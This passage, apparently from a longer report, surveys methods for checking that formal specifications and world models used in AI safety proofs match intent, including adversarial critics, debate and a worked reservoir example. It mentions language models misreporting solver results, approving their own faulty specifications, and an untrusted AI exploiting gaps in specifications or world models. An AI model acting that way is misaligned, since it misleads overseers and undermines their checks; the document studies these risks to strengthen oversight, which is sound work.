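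Back-translation is another common check. A model turns the formal statement back into ordinary language, and a person or a second model compares the result with the original. The person does not need to know Lean, but the model's translation may hide the error. Given the faulty matrix statement, it could easily write "closed under products and inverses", which matches the textbook word for word. Mohammad and Sheikh tested these checks on statements they had altered by fixed rules. Back-translation caught 59% of the alterations and a model judge caught 63%, when each wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful statements. A mismatch can also help with repairs. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses it to find the translation step that failed, and redoes only that step.

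### Proving two versions equivalent

If a trusted formal version of the claim exists, a proof assistant can compare the new translation with it. Proving that each statement implies the other is too weak a test, because any two theorems imply each other if each can be proved on its own. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem both now have Lean proofs, so Lean can confirm that they are equivalent in this sense. As AI systems get better at proving theorems, more unrelated pairs will pass the test.

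An established test called BEq+ is designed to avoid this by allowing the prover only a few simple tactics. It works fairly well on ordinary translations, but it accepted as equivalent 94–96% of the pairs of unrelated true statements that Yu and colleagues assembled to expose the weakness.

Li and colleagues restrict the steps of the proof instead of the strength of the prover. Under their rule, each statement must turn into the other through a chain of steps of four kinds:

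- rearranging the logic, for example by swapping the order of two conditions;
- rewriting with an equation or an equivalence from the library;
- changing variables;
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping one of two claims joined by "and".

A program reads the full proof that Lean checked and rejects it if it contains a kind of step that is not permitted, apart from a few recorded exceptions. On 1,303 pairs of statements from a standard benchmark, the paper's own search program accepted 65.6% of the equivalent pairs and none of the others. BEq+ accepted 61.8% of the equivalent pairs, but 4.2% of all the pairs it accepted were not equivalent.

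The difference is greater when a language model writes the proofs. Under two of the four prompts Li and colleagues tried, a model proved both directions for about two in five of the non-equivalent pairs, but their audit accepted none of these. Under the best prompt, the audit also confirmed 81.1% of the equivalent pairs, compared with 65.4% for the search program alone. A stronger prover thus finds more true matches under this rule without accepting false ones.

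ACE, a program by Yu and colleagues, uses the structure of the statements by comparing hypotheses with hypotheses and conclusions with conclusions. It reports "inconclusive" when it can prove neither a match nor a mismatch. It accepted none of the unrelated pairs or the statements with small edits, but it also does not accept some harmless rewordings, such as *a* < *b* and *a* + 1 < *b* + 1.

Any test of whether a translation is faithful has to limit how much calculation the translation may contain. Min and colleagues give the example of the claim that the integral of 2*x*³ ln(*x*² + 1) from 0 to 1 is positive. Replacing ln(*x*² + 1) with ln(1 + *x*²) clearly doesn't change the claim. The integral equals exactly ¼, so one could also "translate" the claim as ¼ > 0, but most readers would object to that translation. Where to set the limit depends partly on how much calculation the reader does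 without noticing.

Equivalence tests also inherit any mistake in the trusted version. According to Min and colleagues, later researchers had to correct 118 of the 371 human-written statements in ProofNet, a widely used benchmark. A bigger limitation for oversight is that a new claim from an untrusted AI usually has no trusted formal version. Equivalence tests are therefore more useful for training and grading translators than for checking a particular new translation.

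### Fixing the statement before the proof

Settling the formal statement before the proof begins can prevent some errors. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that formalizes research papers and gives the statement and the proof to separate agents. The first agent looks for definitions, writes any that are missing, states the theorem and type-checks it. It then reviews the statement against the paper, comparing the domains, the hypotheses, the order of the quantifiers and the conclusion. Other agents may begin the proof only after the main theorem has passed this review, and they cannot change the statement. An independent Lean kernel then checks that the finished proof establishes the statement that passed review.

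This rule stops an agent that gets stuck from adding a hypothesis to the main theorem, which the author at Washington had noticed happening. It does not apply to every smaller claim within the proof, because reviewing them all would take too much work. The agents ask for a review when the meaning of a claim is in doubt.

Chen and colleagues tested the first agent on 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. With GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, respectively, 97% and 99% of its statements compiled, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged 57% and 62% faithful. When Claude Code, a general coding agent, used the same two models, 41% and 29% of its statements were judged faithful. So the procedure helped considerably, but research papers remain much harder to translate than textbooks, even allowing for mistakes by the judge.

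A fixed statement can also differ from the original problem from the start. One of the three research results in Chen and colleagues' paper concerns number systems in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0, but their system proved the corresponding theorem for number systems in which this never happens. They disclosed the change, but finding an undisclosed one takes a careful reader or an adversarial test.

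### Contracts, science and policy

For arguments outside mathematics, researchers often use a simpler logic and an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. A contract clause *P* implies a claim *H* if *P* and "not *H*" cannot both be true. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to real non-disclosure agreements. Five language models translated the clauses and claims into logic, and the solver Z3 decided whether each claim followed from the clause, contradicted it or did neither.

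The first difficulty was that much ordinary legal reasoning does not follow strictly from the text. When the researchers relabelled an existing set of examples by the strict standard, 71 claims that had counted as implied no longer did, and only 14 moved the other way. In one example, a clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most readers would conclude that this includes spoken information, but the solver needs an explicit premise that speech is a form of disclosure. People find it hard to say which such premises are allowed. The two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were over whether the text alone was enough.

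The solver's answers matched the new labels in 42% to 75% of cases, depending on the model that did the translation. Always answering "neither" would have scored 48%. Some translations left out necessary premises, others contained invented ones, and some of the code did not run. The models scored higher, up to 83%, when Wang and colleagues asked them to work out the solver's answer themselves. But they often reported a verdict that the solver did not give when the researchers ran it, in 15% of cases for one model and over half for another. An overseer should therefore run the solver separately and never rely on a model's report of its answer.

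Wang and colleagues propose that when the solver finds that a claim does not follow, software could look for the smallest set of extra premises that would make it follow, and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. They have not built this yet, but it would replace a vague question about a whole contract with a few precise ones.

Rules with numbers in them translate more easily than rules about intentions. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a defendant who sold 10 grams of MDMA. Once the statute is encoded, a solver can compare 10 grams with the legal thresholds and find the right sentencing range. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) tested a similar approach, in which a language model extracts the facts and a solver applies the rules. This clearly improved results on objective policies but helped little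 on subjective ones, such as a ban on messages intended to cause harm, because the model often extracted the facts wrongly. The logic of such a rule is simple, but deciding whether a particular message was meant to cause harm is hard, and the solver has to take that decision as given.

The length of some documents is a separate obstacle to translation. Min and colleagues give the example of the US health-privacy regulations, which are hundreds of pages long. To decide who may see a child's medical record, a translator has to combine separate clauses on patients, their representatives and minors. Researchers have formalized parts of such documents, but no complete one of that size.

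Translating a scientific argument into Lean can remove its scientific content. *FormalScience* (2026), which translated physics problems, describes a proof that treated charge and radius as plain real numbers and skipped all the vector calculus, so Lean verified little of the physics. Even a perfect translation would leave out the step from observations to a general law. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) points out that no amount of data can formally prove a generalization. That step therefore needs a judge, just as the claim about the reservoir's inflows does.

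### Bracketing an ambiguous sentence

An ambiguous sentence may have no single correct translation. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) instead look for one formula that is at least as strict as the sentence and another that is at most as strict. Their example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated," for which a language model might suggest several formal versions. The strictest require certificates from both computers and a further condition, such as a signed token. A looser version requires only the certificates, and the loosest accepts any valid credentials.

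A solver first arranges these versions by logical strength. A language model then moves from stricter to looser versions, checking at each step whether the extra cases that the looser version allows still satisfy the rule. The search stops at the loosest version that is still strict enough. A second search, in the opposite direction, finds the strictest version that follows from the rule. The cases between these two versions are ambiguous, and the method produces a formula that describes them exactly, so that a person can decide what the rule should mean for them.

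The right formula for a sentence depends on its role in an assume-guarantee contract. A guarantee must be at least as strict as the sentence, and an assumption must claim no more than the sentence does. Suppose that waves on the reservoir never rise more than *w* above the average level. Proving *h<sub>t</sub>* < *c* − *w* guarantees that the water will not overtop the dam, even if the operator counts waves as overtopping. Another proof that relies on that promise can safely assume only *h<sub>t</sub>* < *c*.

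Acar and Goldweber, who work at Amazon Web Services, tested the method on 20 cloud-security rules, with experts checking the results. It never chose a formula that was too loose to enforce. Choosing the most common translation was unsafe in 25% of cases, and asking a model to pick the most consistent one was unsafe in 10%. Asking the same model about each formula as a whole, without the ordering, was unsafe in 25% of cases and led it to reject every formula in another 30%. This is good evidence that the narrow questions explain the method's better results.

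Acar and Goldweber proved in Lean that the method is safe as long as the model never wrongly answers yes. A wrong no only makes the result stricter or looser than it needed to be. But whether a yes is right is still a judgement about ordinary language, and the model sometimes gets it wrong. They confirmed three unsafe choices in a further 152 rules, and there may be more, because they inspected only the cases that another model had flagged.

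## Testing whether a formal statement says what was meant

Careful reading does not reliably find mistakes in a formal statement. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and it forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated test found that a program could meet it by always returning an empty list, because it did not require the result to include the common elements. Replacing one "implies" with "if and only if" fixed the specification.

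The reviewers would probably have noticed the problem if someone had shown them the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] and asked whether an empty list was an acceptable answer. Adversarial review is a search for cases like this, so that a person can judge one case instead of the whole formal text.

### Judging one case at a time

First, a critic, either a person or an AI, looks for a concrete case where the formal statement and the intention seem to differ. A machine then confirms how the formal statement classifies the case. Finally, someone who knows the intention decides whether that classification is right, without having to read the formal statement. Nobody has to trust the critic, because a case has no effect unless the machine confirms the classification and the person objects to it.

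The earlier sorting specification, which requires only an output in ascending order, could look like this in Lean:

```lean
def SortSpec (input output : List ℤ) : Prop :=
  output.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

The second line requires each number in the output to be no larger than any number after it. The critic proposes the input [3, 1, 2] with an empty list as the output. Lean confirms that the specification accepts this pair by checking a one-line proof:

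```lean
example : SortSpec [3, 1, 2] [] := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The reviewer sees only one question, whether a sorting program may return an empty list when its input is 3, 1, 2. The reviewer says no, so the author adds a clause requiring the output to have the same elements as the input.

This clause can also go wrong. Suppose it requires only that every number in the input appear in the output, and the reverse. The critic then proposes the input [2, 1, 2] with the output [1, 2]. The specification accepts this pair, but the reviewer rejects it because a 2 has disappeared. The next version requires the output to be a permutation of the input, with each number appearing as often as before:

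```lean
def SortSpec (input output : List ℤ) : Prop :=
  output.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ output.Perm input
```

For any list of whole numbers, exactly one output meets both conditions, so the critic has no more wrong outputs to find, though most specifications are harder to finish than this one.

The same procedure would suit the reservoir's operator, who may not know Lean. A critic could describe an hour in which storm waves wash over the crest while the average water level is five centimetres below it. The machine would confirm that the formal definition of overtopping counts this hour as safe, and the operator would decide whether the definition should count it that way.

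For a theorem, the case is usually an object that the theorem should cover but does not, or one that it covers but should not. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, a 2026 audit of textbook material in Lean, describes a result that the textbook states for every *n* but the Lean version proves only for *n* from 1 to 7, so *n* = 8 shows the difference. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a manuscript in OpenAI's collection of AI-generated mathematics that requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles. The Lean version omits the requirement, as its documentation acknowledges, so a critic could offer a three-dimensional complex.

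### Too weak, too strong or vacuous

A program specification usually has a precondition, which describes the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the correct outputs for each one. Either part can be too weak or too strong. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the four possible defects with a program that must return the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent.

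| Defect | Faulty specification | Case that exposes it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition too weak | Allows any position that holds the number | Accepts position 3 for 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], though the first 20 is at position 1 | A wrong program can pass |
| Postcondition too strong | Does not allow −1 | Rejects −1 for 24 in the same list | A correct program fails |
| Precondition too weak | Does not require a sorted list | Accepts [3, 2, 3] as an input | A correct program can fail |
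| Precondition too strong | Requires each number to be larger than the last | Rejects [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] as an input | The proof does not cover some valid inputs |

We can test whether a specification is faithful by checking that it accepts valid inputs and correct outputs, and rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs. (Researchers call these properties soundness and completeness, but Agarwal and colleagues use the two words in the opposite sense to Lahiri.) When the program comes from an untrusted AI, the dangerous defects are a postcondition that is too weak and a precondition that is too strong, because either can let a bad program through. A postcondition that is too strong or a precondition that is too weak makes good programs fail, which somebody is likely to notice.

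A specification can be both too weak and too strong. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. A language model wrote a postcondition that was too weak, because it required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter. A method that turned "a" into "Q" would have satisfied it. The precondition was too strong, because it excluded valid inputs such as "+". The verifier accepted the specification because the actual method satisfies it.

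At the extreme, a specification is vacuous, meaning it places no real constraint on the program. This happens if every output meets the postcondition or if no valid input meets the precondition. Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications that language models or older tools had written for Java methods. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition. The tool with the highest acceptance rate, Houdini, starts with many conditions built from templates and deletes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input in the tests.

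A critic can easily detect an empty postcondition by changing a correct output and checking whether the specification still accepts it. To detect an impossible precondition, the critic can ask for a valid input that meets it. The same test works for the hypotheses of a theorem, but the example should be an ordinary one. Qiu and colleagues describe a theorem about random processes that covers, for instance, a gambler's winnings from a series of fair bets. Each gain should become known when the bet is over, and should average zero given everything known before it. An early Lean version required each gain to be known before the bet. But a gain that is already known and averages zero must be zero, so the theorem covered only gamblers who never won or lost anything. A critic who asked for any example would have received a series of zeros and found nothing wrong, but checking whether the hypotheses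 allowed bets on coin tosses would have exposed the mistake.

### Running the tests by machine

The machine's part of this procedure can be difficult, because many specifications are logical formulas that a computer cannot simply run. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models try to prove, in the proof assistant Rocq, that a specification accepts a given input and output. If the output is wrong, a proof establishes that the specification is too weak. A failed attempt shows little, because the model may have missed a proof that exists. Even among 164 specifications that human experts had written and reviewed, the best model could prove that only 50 accept every correct test case.

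Misu and colleagues deal with this by having the verifier attempt two proofs for each case, one that the specification accepts it and one that the specification rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, they leave the case out of the score. Agarwal and colleagues also try both proofs, using Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. When neither succeeds, they translate the specification into an ordinary program and run it on the case.

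The benchmark Verus-SpecBench has 581 tasks from the programming-contest site Codeforces. Contestants there can "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input designed to break it. These hacks make good adversarial tests. If Codeforces rejected a hack as an invalid input, a faithful precondition should reject it too. If the input was valid and the rival's program gave a wrong answer, a faithful postcondition should reject that answer. AI agents wrote the specifications after seeing three sample tests, all of which a faithful specification should accept. The specifications then had to pass every hidden test, an average of more than 200 per task.

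The best agent, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed all the tests for 77.8% of the tasks, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% if the tests had not included cases that a specification should reject, so many of its specifications were too weak. In one task, the program had to pair up numbers with no common factor, but the model's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6. Agarwal and colleagues checked 187 of the tasks for which the model had written a faulty specification, and it could write a correct program for 153 of them, so it often understood the task itself. Newer models probably write better specifications.

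The benchmark also shows how much a model judge can miss. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, using the original task and a few of its tests. Of the 191 that compiled but failed a test, it approved 49 (26%), even though a machine could confirm each failure. It also rejected 26 of the 336 specifications that passed every test, though some of those rejections may have been right, since a finite set of tests can miss errors too.

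*Spec-Harness* reports four separate scores, one for each defect in the table, so that an AI agent can see which part of a specification to change and in which direction. Misu and colleagues tested specifications with correct outputs and with slightly altered ones, such as a number increased by 1. Of the specifications the verifier had accepted, only 35.6% passed at least three-quarters of the tests of both kinds. They then let coding agents see their scores on one set of tests while writing specifications, and graded the finished specifications on another set. With this feedback, Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, met the same standard on 75% of tasks in one benchmark, up from 60%, and on 41% in another, up from 25%. Claude Code, running the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, also improved, though the verifier accepted fewer of its specifications because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

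These scores are imperfect substitutes for human judgement. When two doctoral students rated 100 specifications, the overall pass mark matched their ratings on 67. A bigger problem for oversight is that *Spec-Harness* finds the correct outputs by running a reference implementation that the benchmark supplies. If an untrusted AI has written a new program, there may be no trusted implementation to run, and using the AI's own program instead would build its mistakes into the tests.

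### Finding cases where translations disagree

A second translation is one source of good cases. A solver can find a case that satisfies one formal statement but not the other, though it cannot compare either statement with an intention. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) applies this method to larger sets of candidate statements. In its example, a building has a secure lab that only researchers may enter, and four candidate rules specify who may hold which keys. One rule forbids employees to hold any keys, while another forbids only keys to the lab. Two cases are enough to choose between the four rules, and one of these cases checks whether an employee may have no keys.

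Separating *N* candidates takes at least log<sub>2</sub> *N* cases and at most *N* − 1. Two cases are enough to separate the four candidates in this example, but the two yes-or-no answers can form only four patterns, and each pattern matches one candidate. The procedure will therefore select a candidate even if all four are wrong. With more cases, some patterns match no candidate, and a reviewer whose answers form one of them learns that the right specification is missing.

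*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents a similar tool, Monty, for claims about Java code. Many earlier tools assume that the code is correct and choose a translation that it satisfies. With code from an untrusted AI, a bug could then determine the specification, which would defeat the purpose of the check. Monty instead keeps both the most plausible translation that the code satisfies and the most plausible one that it does not. The user then answers a question about a case where the two differ. For a claim about inserting an item into a list, the case was inserting null, Java's empty value. The evidence for this last step is thin, because it was used only nine times with each of two models on the main set of 416 claims, and a program given the right answer took the place of the user.

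TiCoder, a related system that Lahiri helped develop, looks for inputs on which several AI-written programs give different outputs, then asks the user whether a proposed output is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly was 40% without TiCoder and 84% with it.

These methods can reveal a mistake only if the candidates differ on it. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) notes that TiCoder can ask only about points on which its sampled programs disagree. If one model writes all the candidates and misreads the request the same way each time, no case will reveal the mistake. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) used years of attempts by people learning the specification language Alloy. These included an average of 137 wrong specifications with different meanings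 for each requirement, and 312 for the rule "A professor cannot teach colleagues". A handful of candidates will cover few of these, so a critic should also look for errors that all the candidates share.

### A debate about what a statement means

The review becomes a debate if another AI defends the formal statement. The defender proposes a translation and earns a reward if it survives the critic's challenges. The critic earns a reward by producing a case that the machine confirms and that, in the person's judgment, the formal statement gets wrong. The defender may reply to a case, for example by quoting a definition in the source that settles how to treat it.

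If only wrong outputs counted against the defender, it could protect itself by making the specification too strong, so the critic must also be rewarded for finding valid cases that the specification rejects. The critic should be penalized when a case fails, or it could overwhelm the reviewer with weak objections. Limiting the length of the formal statement may also help, because a defender could otherwise hide a flaw in a complicated one.

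Parts of this design already exist. *CriticLean* (2025) trained a model to judge whether Lean statements match their sources. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in theoretical computer science, uses two panels of AI jurors to check each Lean statement. One panel compares the original problem with a back-translation of the Lean, without seeing the Lean itself. The other reads the Lean and looks for loopholes such as vacuous assumptions and trivial solutions. Each panel has three jurors from each of two model families, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and at least two jurors from each family must accept the statement on each panel. The agent that wrote the statement can revise it but does not argue with the jurors.

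A single judge is already fairly good at this task. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 statements from real Lean projects, giving them the definitions each statement relied on. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with the reference labels 82.7% of the time. This may overstate its accuracy, because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote most of the labels and a person reviewed only the uncertain cases.

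The best evidence on what a critic would add comes from other tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and logic puzzles. An AI proposed an answer and argued for it before a weaker AI judge, either alone or with a critic that could agree or disagree. The researchers scored the judge, giving equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. The improvement came mainly from the judge approving fewer wrong answers.

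In the two pairings where it did not help, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. This is a good reason to require cases from the critic, since the machine then does some of the checking that a weak judge may skip. Elasky and colleagues also found that later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one critique may be enough. But the meaning of a sentence could be more open to argument than the output of a program, so the defender's reply may matter more when the dispute is about meaning.

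### When finding nothing is evidence

A critic's failure to find a counterexample is evidence of faithfulness only if the critic would probably have found one in an unfaithful statement. Let *p* be the probability that the statement is wrong before the search, and *d* the probability that the critic finds a valid case against it if it is wrong. If the reviewer never upholds a case against a faithful statement, the probability that the statement is wrong after an unsuccessful search is

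*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*].

Suppose that 30% of translations are wrong. If the critic catches 90% of the wrong ones, a translation in which it finds no error has about a 4% chance of being wrong. If it catches only 20%, the chance is still about 26%, so the reviewer learns very little from the search.

One way to estimate *d* is to plant known errors in faithful statements and count how many the critic finds. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, as Lahiri says of the altered outputs used to test specifications. A critic that notices every reversed inequality may still overlook a missing assumption that mathematicians rarely mention. *AIProver* (2026) explains that a model that fills in such assumptions "can guess wrong with no signal that it did". A critic built on the same model as the translator might guess the same way, so its *d* would be lowest for the errors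 the translator makes. A critic from another model family should be less prone to this.

More searching also brings diminishing returns. In *Verus-SpecGym*, adding tests exposed more faulty specifications at first, but later tests increasingly caught failures that earlier ones had already found. A critic's failure to find a fault is weak evidence that the specification is correct if the critic gets the same reward either way, because the reward then gives it no incentive to search.

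### No formal ground truth for intent

A sceptic may object that nothing can show a formal statement is faithful, because the intention it should match exists only in somebody's head. Lahiri accepts the premise, writing that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". He calls translating what users want into checkable specifications "intent formalization", and considers validating those specifications its central bottleneck.

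People who cannot read or write a specification can still often say whether a particular output is what they wanted, as the developers in the TiCoder study did. But their answers do not settle every other case. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* quotes the software engineer Martin Fowler's warning that examples "only highlight a few points". A general rule still has to connect those points, and the critic has to keep looking for cases where that rule goes wrong.

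Lahiri also suggests combining several imperfect signals, including tests, altered outputs, targeted questions to the user, and comparisons between a program, its documentation and its formal annotations. Disagreement between any of these is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence if one AI wrote the program, documentation and annotations, because all three may contain the same misunderstanding.

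A specification can also be useful without capturing the whole intention. As Lahiri defines it, intent formalization, unlike autoformalization, can stop after settling the points that people and machines are most likely to misunderstand. In one study he cites, postconditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects. Such partial specifications are worthwhile for ordinary software, but a safety proof needs a more complete one, because an untrusted AI may exploit whatever the specification leaves out.

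Sometimes the user has not yet decided what they want. In Lahiri's example, a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could keep one 2 and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop both and return [1, 3, 4]. A user who has never thought about this has to decide when asked which result they meant. That is fine if the user has the authority to decide, as the reservoir's operator may have when choosing whether waves count as overtopping. It does not work for a published theorem or a statute, whose meaning does not depend on the reviewer's preference.

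These tests assume people can judge the cases. Almost anyone can see that an empty list is not a sorted version of 3, 1, 2, but only a specialist can say whether a theorem in topology should cover a certain three-dimensional complex. If the specification is about harm in the physical world, a case may be a long chain of events whose effects nobody can predict.

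## Attacking the world model behind a safety proof

Judging a plan for running a dam requires predicting the plan's effects. In a safety proof, that prediction comes from the world model, and the proof covers only what can happen in the model.

Let a history be a complete record of the year's inflows, releases and water levels. For a plan π, let *M*(π) be the set of histories that the model allows and *W*(π) the set that could really happen. The proof establishes that every history in *M*(π) is safe. The real reservoir is then safe if

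*W*(π) ⊆ *M*(π),

which means that the model allows everything that could happen under the plan. To attack the model is to look for a history that could happen but that the model rules out.

### How a search for safe plans finds the model's errors

Some invented figures for the reservoir show why such errors matter more when an AI chooses the plan. Suppose the model makes these assumptions:

- The surface area is one million square metres, so a million cubic metres of water raises the level by one metre.
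- A storm brings 300,000 cubic metres an hour for up to 20 hours. At other times the river brings at most 50,000.
- The gate can release up to 200,000 cubic metres an hour.
- At least a day passes between storms.

With the gate fully open, the level rises by 10 centimetres an hour during a storm, or two metres in all, and then falls by at least 15 centimetres an hour, so it drops those two metres within a day. If we ignore sensor error, the dam is safe as long as the water is more than two metres below the crest whenever a storm begins.

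Now suppose the last assumption is wrong, and a second storm can arrive six hours after the first. The level may fall by only 90 centimetres in between, so the second storm could take the water 1.1 metres over the crest. A controller that always keeps 3.1 metres free would prevent this. Both controllers have valid safety proofs in the model. But the operator also wants to store water for a nearby town, and asks the AI for the provably safe controller that stores the most. The AI's search therefore selects the one that leaves two metres free, which stores 1.1 million cubic metres more but is safe only under the model's mistaken assumption.

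Even an honest AI can choose plans that rely on errors in its world model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of models that AI systems learn from data, notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. In its example, a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, predicts a clear path and drives into the obstacle. A dishonest AI would be worse, because it might know about the error and look for plans that exploit it.

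### What people can audit

Such errors are easier to find in some kinds of world model than in others. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of the table below lists what a reviewer could examine at each level.

| Level | World model | What people can audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI's training data and design | The data and the AI's behaviour |
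| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Its predictions, against observations |
| 2 | A learned system that generates models of causes and their probabilities | Also whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps written with AI help, that experts have audited in full | Every variable, causal link and probability |
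| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound simplification of fundamental physics | The physical laws, the starting conditions and the range in which the laws hold |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification |

The sorting specification belongs at Level 5, because whether a list is in order does not depend on facts about the physical world. One system can mix levels. The reservoir's equation for the water level is close to Level 4 because it comes from the conservation of mass, though nobody has derived it formally. The limits on storms come from hydrologists and river records, so they reach Level 3 at best. If the operator replaced those limits with a neural network that predicts inflows from weather maps, that part would drop to Level 1.

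A reviewer at Level 1 can do little more than compare predictions with measurements, and a good average score may hide the errors that matter. A network could predict the reservoir's level to the centimetre on 360 days of the year and be badly wrong on the five days of flooding.

Level 4 has a gap too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Similarly, nobody can work out from physics alone how many dead trees lie beside the river, so somebody has to go and count them.

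### Searching for surprising and unwanted histories

Two years before that paper, David Dalrymple's draft *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), published under the name davidad, proposed a way to organise the review by dividing the work among many AI services and human reviewers. AI "modellers" turn scientific data and human ideas into a formal world model, and people check their work much as programmers review each other's code. AI "elicitors" help people express what they want in the model's formal language.

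Some of the services are adversarial. Some modellers search for histories that the current model allows but people would find very surprising. Some elicitors search for histories that satisfy everything people have asked for but that people would strongly reject. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) compares the second search to red-teaming, in which a team attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses.

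At the reservoir, a modeller might report that during the worst flood the model allows, the spillway (the channel that carries water from the gate past the dam) runs at full capacity for 20 hours without interruption. This would surprise a hydrologist who knows the river, because floods there bring down trees. The model has no way to represent a blocked spillway. To repair it, let *u<sub>t</sub>* be the release that the program commands and *k<sub>t</sub>* the fraction that gets through, so that

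*r<sub>t</sub>* = *k<sub>t</sub>u<sub>t</sub>*, with ½ ≤ *k<sub>t</sub>* ≤ 1.

The proof must now hold for every value of *k<sub>t</sub>* in that range. In the worst case, only 100,000 cubic metres an hour get through and a storm raises the level by four metres, so the controller has to leave twice as much room.

An elicitor might describe a year in which the water never reaches the crest, but only because the program opens the gate fully one Saturday and floods a campsite downstream. The operator rejects this and limits releases to 150,000 cubic metres an hour. This time the world model was right, but the list of wishes was incomplete. The new limit also makes the gate less able to keep up with a storm.

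| What the theorem must cover | Room needed below the crest |
|---|---|
| One storm at a time | 2.0 m |
| Two storms, six hours apart | 3.1 m |
| One storm, with releases limited to protect the campsite | 3.0 m |
| One storm, with the spillway half blocked | 4.0 m |
| Two storms, six hours apart, with the spillway half blocked | 7.7 m |

The requirement in the last row may be impractical. If the town's supply requires the water to stay within five metres of the crest, no controller can meet both requirements. The operator might then pay for a floating barrier that keeps trees away from the spillway. That would justify a narrower range for *k<sub>t</sub>*, but a judge would have to decide whether the barrier works.

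The proofs also get harder. A proof for a single storm only has to track how many hours of the storm remain, but a proof for two storms needs separate conditions for the time before the storms, the first storm, the gap between them and the second storm. If a blockage can begin at any hour, the number of cases grows again.

Any useful theorem still has to assume that the storms eventually stop and that some water gets through the spillway. For *n* storms with six-hour gaps and a clear spillway, the controller needs 1.1*n* + 0.9 metres of room, which grows without limit as *n* increases. If the spillway is completely blocked, the level could rise by 1.2 metres a day even in fine weather.

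Dalrymple's draft also calls for version control, which programmers use to track changes. It would record who had reviewed each part of the model and where the reviewers disagreed. When the model changed, the formal wishes might have to change too. For instance, once the reservoir's model distinguishes *u<sub>t</sub>* from *r<sub>t</sub>*, somebody must decide which one the campsite limit applies to.

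The draft proposed a system that did not yet exist, and the human review looks like its weakest part. Kolly and Segerie describe the full version as a model of much of human knowledge, which people would verify line by line. Dalrymple is hopeful partly because Google's programmers have reviewed billions of lines of code. He also warns that reading an AI's explanation of a model is no substitute for understanding the model. Code review is encouraging evidence that large groups can inspect large formal texts, but programmers can also run code to see whether it fails, and nobody can test a model of the next century's floods that way.

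### Held-out data and rival models

A search for surprising histories can return only histories that the model allows, so it cannot reveal possibilities that the model leaves out. For example, if a model rules out storms less than a day apart, the search will return only years in which storms are further apart, and these look normal. Reviewers need evidence from outside the model to find what is missing.

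One source is data that the modellers have not seen. Suppose the river has 40 years of records, and the operator gives the modellers 30 and withholds 10. If one of the withheld years contains two storms six hours apart, the assumption fails. The withheld years must also be absent from the AI's training data, or the AI could fit the model to them.

If the ten years contain no violation, that is only weak evidence that the assumption holds. If the river breaks the assumption with probability *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without a violation is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Even if *p* were 26%, ten clean years would happen about one time in twenty. A hundred clean years would be about as likely if *p* were 3%, and the climate may have changed over that time.

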